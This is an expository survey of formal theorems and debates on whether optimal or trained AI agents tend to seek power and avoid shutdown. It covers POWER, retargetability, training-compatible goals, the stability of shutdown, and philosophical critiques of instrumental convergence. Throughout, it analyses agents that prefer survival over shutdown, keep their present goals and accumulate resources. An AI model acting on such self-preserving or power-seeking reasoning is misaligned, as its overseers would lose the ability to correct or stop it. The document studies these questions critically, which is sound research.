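| Proposition 6.9, part 2 | The same copy condition, and the agent can reach the states that follow u or u′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s | u has at least as high a probability of being optimal as u′ | Every discount rate |
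| Theorem 6.13 | A set D of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a set D′, and no other non-dominated outcome shares a state with either set | D has at least as high a probability of containing an optimal outcome as D′ | Average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can reach and remain in a given state with certainty, and can do the same with at least one other state | Some other outcome has at least as high a probability of being optimal as remaining in the given state | Average reward only |

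Each result also has a condition for ruling out the reverse inequality. For the first four, the larger set must have a non-dominated member outside the copy, and for the corollary there must be a third state in which the agent can remain. The four-state example meets both conditions, thanks to b. The reverse inequality then fails for some distributions, including every continuous and bounded one with independent, identically distributed rewards. Individual orbits can still be tied. (The strict versions of Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 exclude the limiting cases γ = 0 and γ = 1.)

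Proposition 6.9 applies to the choice at start, so at every discount rate, going to a is optimal for at least half of the strict preferences in each orbit. But the copy condition is hard to meet with discounting, because a copy has to match the timing of visits exactly. Suppose the agent has to pass through a corridor state c on its way from start to a. Going to off still gives 9 discounted visits to one state, but going to c and then staying in a gives 0.9 visits to c and 8.1 to a, so no relabelling turns one into the other.

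The conclusion can also fail here. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a reward function gives 1 in every state except one, where it gives 0. Its orbit has five members, one for each state that can have the 0. If the 0 is at off, the agent prefers the corridor. If it is at c or a, the agent prefers off, because the other route includes at least one step without reward. If it is at start or b, the agent is indifferent. So two members of the orbit favour off and one favours the corridor.

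Average reward ignores the time spent in the corridor, so the long-run outcomes are the same as before and Theorem 6.13 applies. This is why the average-reward results cover more environments. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move between three similar rooms. Its long-run outcomes fall into three similar groups, one for each room, and permutations can swap these groups.

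The requirement that other outcomes share no states with D or D′ is also necessary. Suppose an agent can go to terminal state x, go to terminal state y, or take a gamble that ends in y or z with equal probability. Swapping x and y turns the outcome x into the outcome y, so the set containing only y contains a copy of the set containing only x. But the gamble can also end in y. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 0, 2 and 3 to the three states, going to x is best in three, going to y in two and the gamble in one. Going to x is best when x, y and z have rewards 2, 0 and 3. Swapping the rewards of x and y makes the gamble best instead of y, because the gamble's expected reward is 2.5 and y's reward is only 2.

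### Pac-Man and shutdown

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player moves through a maze and dies if they touch a ghost. They keep the rules of movement but ignore the usual score. Each "game over" screen, with its own final layout of the maze, is a terminal state that can have any reward. In their example, the player dies immediately by going left, but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere.

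By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than this particular "game over" screen. Going left leads only to that screen, so average-optimal players tend not to go left. This conclusion does not depend on the game rewarding survival, because most of the reward functions counted do not resemble the game's actual score.

Turner and Tadepalli reduce the example to three final outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be permuted among these outcomes in six ways. The ghost is best in two permutations, and a fruit is best in the other four. Swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's turns each of the two ghost cases into one where a fruit is best.

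The result is about avoiding immediate death. A player who dies later reaches a different "game over" screen, which counts as one of the alternatives. The corollary also concerns where an agent stays, so it does not imply that the agent avoids passing through a state. For example, under most reward functions it is not optimal for a robot to idle forever at one spot in a room, but the robot may still cross that spot. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so one that is not going to end up there must never enter it.

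Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises the result as showing that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. The proof supports this for average reward when the model represents shutdown as one terminal state and the agent has at least two other permanent outcomes to choose from. If a model had two terminal states for different kinds of shutdown and only one permanent state for survival, then by the same theorem most reward functions would favour shutdown. Whether such counts can serve as probabilities about real agents is a separate question.

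### Where the proof breaks

Random transitions can break the exact copies that the theorem needs, even under average reward. Suppose that in the four-state example the move to a fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent in off. The long-run outcomes from start are now off with certainty, a mixture of 0.1 off and 0.9 a, and a mixture of 0.1 off and 0.9 b. No permutation turns the first outcome into either mixture, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies to the choice between going to off and going to a. The count stays the same in this case, because both choices include at least a 0.1 chance of off and only the remaining 0.9 affects the preference. The agent still prefers off only when off has the highest reward, which happens in 8 of 24 permutations.

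Other kinds of randomness can reverse the result. Suppose the move to a fails with the same probability but leads to one of two additional terminal states, with probability 0.05 each. Use the same reward function, which gives a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in all others. If the 0 is at off, the agent prefers to try for a. If it is at either of the failure states, the agent prefers off, which gives 1 for certain instead of 0.95 on average. The two choices tie in all other cases, so two placements of the 0 favour off and one favours trying for a. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet, and they leave sets of outcomes that are only "almost similar" to future work.

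Overlapping options cause a different problem, because the choice with more POWER may be a detour. Suppose we add one arrow to the original example, from off to a, so that the agent can switch itself back on. A very patient agent in off can now settle in any of three states, and with uniform rewards the POWER of off rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the POWER of a stays at 2/3. Going to off is now the POWER-seeking choice, but it's optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the agent does better to go straight to a whenever a or b has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same figures to show that seeking POWER isn't always optimal.

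The modified example also shows why a copy has to come from an involution. If we relabel a as off, b as a and off as b, both options that begin by going to a become options that begin by going to off. Without the involution requirement, Proposition 6.9 would then imply that going to off is optimal at least as often as going to a, which is false. This relabelling cycles the three states, so applying it twice does not restore the original labels, and step 2 of the swap argument fails.

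These problems do not arise when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. Under average reward, the action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be common where actions are irreversible. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They offer only a conjecture about optimal behaviour close to γ = 1.

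### POWER and empowerment

An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, it equals the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce at that step. If the agent observes the state in the original four-state example, its empowerment is 0 bits in off, where it has one possible future, and 1 bit in a, where it has two. In start, its empowerment depends on the horizon. It is 1 bit for n = 1, because the agent can reach two states, and about 1.58 bits for n = 2, because it can reach three.

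Turner and colleagues object to this arbitrary choice of horizon. They describe a state whose empowerment takes one value for odd n and another for even n, so it has no limit as n grows. POWER, by contrast, has a limit as γ approaches 1.

Another objection to empowerment is that it considers only what the agent can reach at one moment, not the path it takes. Suppose an agent passes through one of two middle states and then ends in one of two terminal states. In one version, each middle state leads to a different terminal state. In the other, the agent can go from either middle state to either terminal state. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions at every horizon, but the agent can choose the better middle state and the better terminal state independently only in the second. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

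Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might handle such cases. Empowerment also has the advantage of not requiring a distribution over reward functions, whereas POWER requires one, and its ranking of two states can reverse when that distribution changes.

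## Extending the count to retargetable and trained agents

The 2021 theorems cover agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality. In their version, a decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each outcome. They permute the parameter and count how often the procedure favours one set of outcomes over another.

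### Retargetability

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. In the Pac-Man example with three outcomes, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A parameter favours B if it makes the procedure more likely to pick an outcome in B than an outcome in A.

A procedure is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. For a utility maximiser, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this. At least as many parameters in each orbit then favour B as favour A, by the same pairing as in the swap argument.

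The n-fold version uses n permutations and gives a larger majority. It has three conditions:

1. Each of the n permutations turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted parameters still belong to the set of parameters under study.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

Suppose m parameters in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into m different parameters that favour B. Because of condition 3, these n groups do not overlap, so together they contain n × m parameters. At least n times as many parameters therefore favour B as favour A.

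In the Pac-Man example, the two swaps (death with the cherry and death with the apple) turn the two permutations that favour death into four different ones that favour a fruit. So n = 2, which explains the earlier 4-to-2 split.

Turner and Tadepalli also show what happens without condition 3, using a procedure that receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It picks death if the order is (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and a fruit otherwise. Either swap turns every death case into a fruit case, but the six results include only three distinct orders, each appearing twice, so the procedure picks death for three orders and a fruit for the other three.

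### Which procedures qualify

The next table shows four procedures under the six permutations. The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The Boltzmann chooser picks an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Boltzmann chooser's probability of a fruit | Satisficer's probability of a fruit |
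|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | death | apple | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | death | cherry | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | apple | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | cherry | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | death | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | death | 1.000 | 1 |

For the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser, four permutations favour a fruit and two favour death. For the satisficer, two favour a fruit and four are ties, which still meets the definition because none favours death.

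Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of the count for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of its options. If B contains n copies of A that permutations can swap with A without disturbing the other copies or the full set of options, then at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit favour B as favour A. The result covers quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options, though the proof assumes that all options are equally likely before the cut. Another researcher proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers, but optimising less hard does not by itself reverse the count.

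A procedure that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable. It picks a fruit with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter, so no parameter favours death and the conditions hold trivially. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, because no permutation changes its choice. The random chooser and the minimiser both mostly end up with a fruit because there are two fruits and one way to die, which shows that the result requires few assumptions about motives.

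A learning algorithm can qualify too. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and observes the reward of each choice. Turner and Tadepalli analyse an ε-greedy learner with five actions and 100 trials. It usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After the trials, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Rewards are fixed, so a single try reveals an action's value, and the learner ends up with the best action with probability at least

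1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

which is about 0.92 for ε = 0.1. If A contains one action and B the other four, the learner is 4-fold retargetable from A to B. At least four times as many permutations of the rewards therefore lead it to settle on an action in B.

### From one half to three quarters

The same method strengthens the 2021 results for optimal agents. In the main example of Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down, enter a room with one state where it can remain, or enter a room with two such states. The 2021 results guarantee that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three quarters by swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of each of the three other states where the agent can remain.

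The four-state example has two such alternatives to off, a and b, so the new bound is two thirds, which matches the split of 8 to 16. The bound applies to average reward and can fail with discounting, as in the split of 11 to 13 at γ = 0.4. It also covers several shutdown states at once, but only in whole-number ratios. For three permanent alternatives to two shutdown states, the theorem guarantees a ratio of 1, and 3/2 is still a conjecture.

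### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli test the idea on a larger example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects items and avoids traps. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that any first action except down is fatal. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, four fifths of the permutations of five different rewards favour a fatal action. If it assigns rewards to long-run outcomes, most permutations favour going down, since a living player can reach more outcomes. Whether most permutations favour survival therefore depends on whether the rewards are assigned to actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes both more useful and more worrying.

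They next ask whether the player leaves the first room. Suppose the reward depends only on what the screen shows at step 1,000, and the agent maximises it perfectly. Let n be the number of reachable screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that do not, rounded down. They prove that at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. They do not calculate n, but argue that it is large because a player who leaves can reach many more combinations of points, items and rooms.

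A designer would be more likely to reward items than whole screens, so the second model gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's reward with each of the other three gives n = 3. This is also a proof for perfect maximisers when the rewards are positive.

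The argument about actual learning algorithms is less formal. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so it never obtained the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that changing the rewards for items could not affect DQN, because it would never receive them. It would stay in the first room under every such reward function, so it is not retargetable out of the room.

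They compare it with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. They also allow it to finish with both items, in which case a perfect maximiser with positive rewards would always leave and no swap would be needed. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores the game far better than DQN, to be even more retargetable, but do not prove it.

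They then openly speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, that highly capable agents may pursue internal goals, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. If so, they expect advanced reinforcement learning to produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions. The theorem itself is narrower, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that although it covers more decision rules than the 2021 result, it still describes orbits of objectives, not any particular agent.

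### Goals that fit the training data

Designers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the one they chose. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts the goals an agent could have learned.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behaviour in training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

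In their shutdown setting, the agent faces a state it never visited in training. One action leads with certainty to a terminal shutdown state, also unvisited, and the others keep the agent running. Some of the states it can then reach are recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them.

Let r be the reward for shutdown and q the reward for one recurrent state. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to that state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. Shutdown is worth r, and heading for the recurrent state is worth at least V × q, since no reward is negative. Suppose V is greater than 1 and the agent strictly prefers shutdown.

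1. Then r > V × q ≥ q, so shutdown has the higher reward.
2. After a swap of the two rewards, heading for the recurrent state is worth at least V × r. This is more than r, which is more than q, the new value of shutdown. The agent now avoids shutdown.

If the agent can reach the recurrent state in one step and stay there, V is 10 at γ = 0.9. With r = 5 and q = 0.4, shutdown is worth 5 and the alternative is worth 4. After the swap, shutdown is worth 0.4 and the alternative is worth 50. V is lower for more distant states. At the same γ, if the agent stays in the state once it arrives, V is about 1.09 for a state 22 steps away and 0.98 for one 23 steps away. More states qualify as γ approaches 1.

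Each qualifying recurrent state provides one swap, and each swap gives a different result because it puts the high shutdown reward in a different place. With n such states, the agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, not counting ties. For n = 9, this is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar need several assumptions to turn this share into a probability:

- The agent learns a goal in training, equivalent to a reward function, and acts optimally for it in the new situation.
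- Training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Thorstad rejects this assumption.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough for V to exceed 1 for at least one reachable recurrent state.
- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state that it visited in training.
- The shutdown action always works, and the agent never visited the shutdown state in training.

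The last assumption excludes agents that experienced shutdown during training, since changing the reward for shutdown could then change which training behaviour is optimal.

The proof also seems to need a barrier in the other direction, from the training states to the unvisited ones. Suppose that in training the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and ignores a door to an unvisited state that gives 0.4 per step. If a swap raises the unvisited state's reward to 5, going through the door becomes better and the agent's training behaviour is no longer optimal. The new goal is then outside the training-compatible set, so condition 2 of n-fold retargetability fails. This problem does not arise if the training states do not lead to the states whose rewards are swapped.

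### Whether shutdown pays once or forever

Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown once, because the agent visits the shutdown state only once. In the 2021 paper, the agent stays in a terminal state and collects that state's reward at every later step.

Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, another state gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. The totals, counted from arrival, are as follows.

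| Model | Shutdown | Rival state | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown pays once | 5 | 10 | Rival state |
| Shutdown pays at every step | 50 | 10 | Shutdown |

Whether off gives its reward at every step or only once also affects the counts. In the four-state example with γ = 0.9, going to off is best in 8 of the 24 permutations of the rewards 0 to 3 if off gives its reward at every step. If it gives its reward only once, going to off is never best, because off is then worth at most 3 and the agent can always get at least 9 by going to a.

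Rewarding shutdown only once also makes the proof easier with discounting, because the rival state's discounted visit count then only has to exceed 1. If shutdown is rewarded at every step from then on, a delay in reaching the rival state can make the swap argument fail, as in the earlier corridor example.

The ban on negative rewards matters under this convention because an agent that loses 1 per step while running would rather lose 5 once by shutting down than lose 10 by continuing. Which convention is correct depends on whether the agent's goal assigns value to the time after shutdown. A reward of 5 for shutdown means something different in the two models, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

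### When agents that shut down continue to do so

Krakovna and Kramar assume a drastic change between training and use. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study small changes instead. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP still does so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

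Their first theorem concerns nearly optimal policies for a known reward function. Suppose that every policy whose value is within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, from any starting state. In a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average.

"Similar" here has a precise meaning. The distance between two states is

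d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions of [ c × (difference in reward) + (1 − c) × W ]

where c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the lowest cost of turning one state's probabilities for the next state into the other's, and moving probability between two next states costs more the greater the distance d between them. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. The theorem requires this distance to be below some threshold δ, and every safe state in the new MDP to be more than √δ away from every unsafe one.

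The result fails without that gap. Gunter and colleagues construct a "playing dead" state that is almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent can earn a tiny reward there and has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. They then make every route to shutdown lead to this state instead. The new MDP can be arbitrarily close to the original, yet the agent never shuts down.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the agent eventually shuts down. Giving any MDP a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutdown at every step would satisfy the definition with N = 1,000, even though the agent could do harm or resist shutdown before then. The permitted change δ may also be too small to be useful.

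Their second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and does not require a reward function. The states include the model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its input internally, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. The policy must respond smoothly to changes in the embeddings, with a limit on how fast its probabilities can change. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small change to the MDP can then cause only a limited drop in the probability of shutdown, although it can cause a sudden rise. For sufficiently small changes, the drop is less than the size of the change multiplied by

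k × (k + 1) × (number of safe states), where k = 1/(1 − λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent may still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the agent tends to spend a long time in those states. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for agents that run for a long time before shutting down.

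The size of the change combines shifts in the transition probabilities with shifts in the embeddings. The weight on the embeddings grows with the number of states and with how sharply the policy can respond, both of which may be very large for a language model. Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because models that are better at distinguishing tests from real use will represent the two more differently.

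## Whether a count of goals gives a probability about agents

In the four-state example, 16 of the 24 permutations of the rewards 0 to 3 favour going to a, and 8 favour going to off. We can infer that an agent with an unknown goal will avoid shutdown with probability 2/3 only if we assume that every permutation is equally likely to be its goal. To get from a count to a probability, we need a measure over goals, a rule that assigns each goal a weight.

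Suppose the agent is w times as likely to be given any one permutation that favours off as any one that favours a. The probability that it goes to off is then 8w/(8w + 16), or w/(w + 2). This is 1/3 for w = 1, 1/2 for w = 2 and 0.83 for w = 10. So if designers or training make each goal that favours off twice as likely as each goal that favours a, the agent is as likely to shut down as to survive, even though twice as many goals favour survival.

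Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting every member of an orbit equally, but they acknowledge that "some orbit elements are more empirically likely to be specified than other orbit elements". Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they may find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and colleagues also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

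### How the count depends on the list of outcomes

If someone weights goals equally because they know nothing about an agent's goal, the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. Suppose the modeller replaces off with k terminal states, which might differ in the final contents of the agent's memory, and the agent can go directly to any of them. Under average reward, it is optimal for the agent to reach the permanent outcome with the highest reward. The permanent outcomes are now a, b and the k terminal states, and each is best in an equal share of the permutations. Some form of shutdown is therefore best in k/(k + 2) of the permutations, which is 1/3 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 0.8 for k = 8.

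Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' two-room example with "Dreamland", a network of states that each stand for a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move from any state there to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room. The 2021 theorem then implies that, at every discount rate, at least as many permutations favour entering Dreamland as favour entering either room.

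Anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept that designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them all about equally. In the four-state example, if all k versions of off must have the same reward, the share of goals that favour shutdown returns to 1/3. But then rewards can no longer be permuted freely among states, and Turner and colleagues relied on that to reach their conclusion about shutdown.

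An outcome can also be a sequence of states or actions. Suppose the agent acts for ten steps and has two buttons at each step. From the start state, one button leads to off and the other to a. In a, one button keeps the agent there and the other moves it to b. In off and b, the buttons do nothing. A goal could rank final states, full sequences of states or full sequences of button presses. If no two outcomes have the same utility, the share of permutations that favour off equals the share of outcomes reached by going to off first.

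| What the goal ranks | Outcomes through off | Outcomes through a | Share favouring off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Final state, with off split into eight | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sequence of states | 1 | 10 | 1/11 |
| Sequence of button presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The bias against shutdown disappears in the last row because an agent in the off state can still press its useless buttons in as many ways as a running agent can. Excluding goals about button presses requires an assumption about what agents want, even though such goals are strange.

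A defender of the counts can reply that the states of a real environment are not the modeller's free choice. The laws of physics settle what an agent can bring about, and an agent that has shut down can't bring about anything. Splitting off into eight states raised the share to 0.8 only because the agent could pick which of the eight it ended up in. If chance decides instead, going to off is a single lottery, worth the average of the k rewards. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that this average beats both a and b is

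1/4 + 1/(12k)

which is 1/3 for k = 1 and only 0.26 for k = 8. Describing shutdown in more detail, without giving the agent any control over those details, makes shutdown slightly less likely to be optimal. On this view, Dreamland is a different environment, and it is no surprise that agents with arbitrary goals would often want to go there.

This is a good answer to the charge that the modeller can get any result by relabelling, but it does not supply a measure. An agent that is still running can arrange the dust in a room in countless ways. Whether these arrangements count as separate outcomes depends on whether the agent's goal could concern dust, which we can't determine from the physics of the room.

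### Where an agent's goals come from

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little from permutations about how an agent came by its values. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a person who would rather rob her, but that does not mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations of the four values, down from one of two. Yet having these extra options hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks the same holds for a superintelligent agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

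The best reply treats the count as a starting point, before any evidence about training, and uses it to calculate how far training must shift the probabilities. For helping to be best with probability 0.99, upbringing must make each set of values that favours helping about 300 times as likely as each set that doesn't. Human upbringing may well achieve this, but whether training does the same for shutdown is an empirical question. Tarsney describes a modest version of the argument, in which a default tendency towards some behaviour is a reason not to be extremely confident, before deployment, that training has removed it. This still assumes that the equal-weight count is a sensible default, which Thorstad disputes.

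Krakovna and Kramar partly avoid this objection by counting only training-compatible goals, but they treat all of those as equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad illustrates the implication with a person who comes across an unattended albino snake, having never seen one before. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If training did not constrain behavior in unfamiliar situations, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each further option. Thorstad argues that current AI systems learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

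The swap argument can survive without exactly equal weights. Suppose each swapped goal is at least c times as likely as the goal it came from. With n swaps, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least

cn/(1 + cn)

not counting ties. For n = 9, this is 0.9 when c = 1, 0.5 when c = 1/9 and 0.08 when c = 1/100. The result therefore tolerates moderate differences in likelihood, but generalisation of the kind that Thorstad describes could make c very small.

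A bias towards simple goals could move c in either direction. Suppose training makes a goal half as likely for each extra bit in its shortest description. If the agent has learned to do what its operators ask, that rule already covers shutdown requests, and a goal that makes an exception for shutdown is longer. Ten extra bits would make c equal to 1/1,024, and the guarantee from nine swaps would fall below 1%. If the agent has instead learned to finish its task, a goal that makes an exception for stopping on request is longer. Ten extra bits would then make shutdown-friendly goals less likely, and the guarantee would rise above 99.9%.

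Which case applies depends on what training contained. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would improve safety. But this is an informal worry about training data. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem adds no evidence for it, because the theorem assumes how agents generalise.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

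Even a reliable prediction that agents will avoid shutdown would not complete the wider argument that AI threatens humanity. According to Thorstad, that argument depends on agents pursuing their goals to a degree that would permanently disempower people. The claim that agents would resist shutdown comes later, as a reply to the objection that people could switch such an agent off.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek POWER to save the whales.

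Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on whether their aims conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings without reducing the others' power. But when agents want different things and none will give in, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. An agent that resists its operators' attempt to shut it down is already in such a conflict. That makes shutdown avoidance dangerous in itself, but the conflict is over one decision, and the 2021 theorems don't show that it extends to control over humanity in general.

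### Random desires

The idea behind all these theorems is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligent machines. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the claim with ordinary decision theory instead of an MDP. The paper imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each "world", a way that things could turn out. It grants that these desires are random in the following sense:

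1. The expected number is the same for every world.
2. Numbers above and below that average by the same amount are equally likely.
3. Learning Sia's number for one world reveals nothing about the others.

In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Sia's desires give each world a number, and we can reflect every number around the average, so that a number above the average becomes equally far below it, and vice versa. The new desires are just as likely as the old ones and reverse Sia's preference.

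With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow focuses on decisions in which the worlds are detailed enough to include which act Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. If the utilities of the worlds also follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many independent utilities, so it tends to be close to the middle. An act that can lead to only one world is more often either the best or the worst option. For example, suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others gives equal chances of four worlds. The first act is best with probability 0.40, and the others with probability 0.30 each. Gallow sees no reason why acts that leave less to chance should involve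 gaining resources or staying alive. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving its own intelligence, since it could not predict what it would then choose.

Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards choices that allow more choices later, and it matches the permutation counts. Suppose five prizes are offered, one each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If the five outcomes are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it waits on the first day with probability 0.8. Sia is still equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but four of the five plans begin with waiting.

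The other bias is towards keeping present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, and changing them gives it a third. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds have the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This does support one item on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases like this one.

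A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so Sia will probably play. It is also unclear whether eliminating humans would give Sia more choices, since other agents force decisions on it. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best.

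The independence assumption is the weakest part of this analysis. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, however much they differ otherwise. Under Gallow's third condition, we could learn nothing about the value it assigns to one of those worlds from the value it assigns to the other. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that objections should target the distribution over desires, and asked which distribution critics would use instead. Gallow also admitted not knowing which bias would be stronger when an early act gives Sia more choices but leaves more to chance.

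### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney defends more of the instrumental convergence claim than Gallow does. In Tarsney's model, an agent's position in a decision tree determines which lotteries over final outcomes it can obtain. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric between outcomes, gives every region of possible utility functions positive probability, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

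A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney then proposes four definitions of when one position gives more power than another.

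| Definition | The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other position's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A set that extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

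The first two results do not use the symmetry condition. If an agent can get everything from position A that it could get from position B, it does at least as well from A, whatever its goal. These results therefore avoid most of the dispute about how to weight goals. Tarsney argues that they apply to survival if a living agent could, by doing nothing, get the same lottery it would get if it were dead. The results also imply that an agent may accept some risk to reach a more powerful position, and that under interiority it will always accept a small enough risk.

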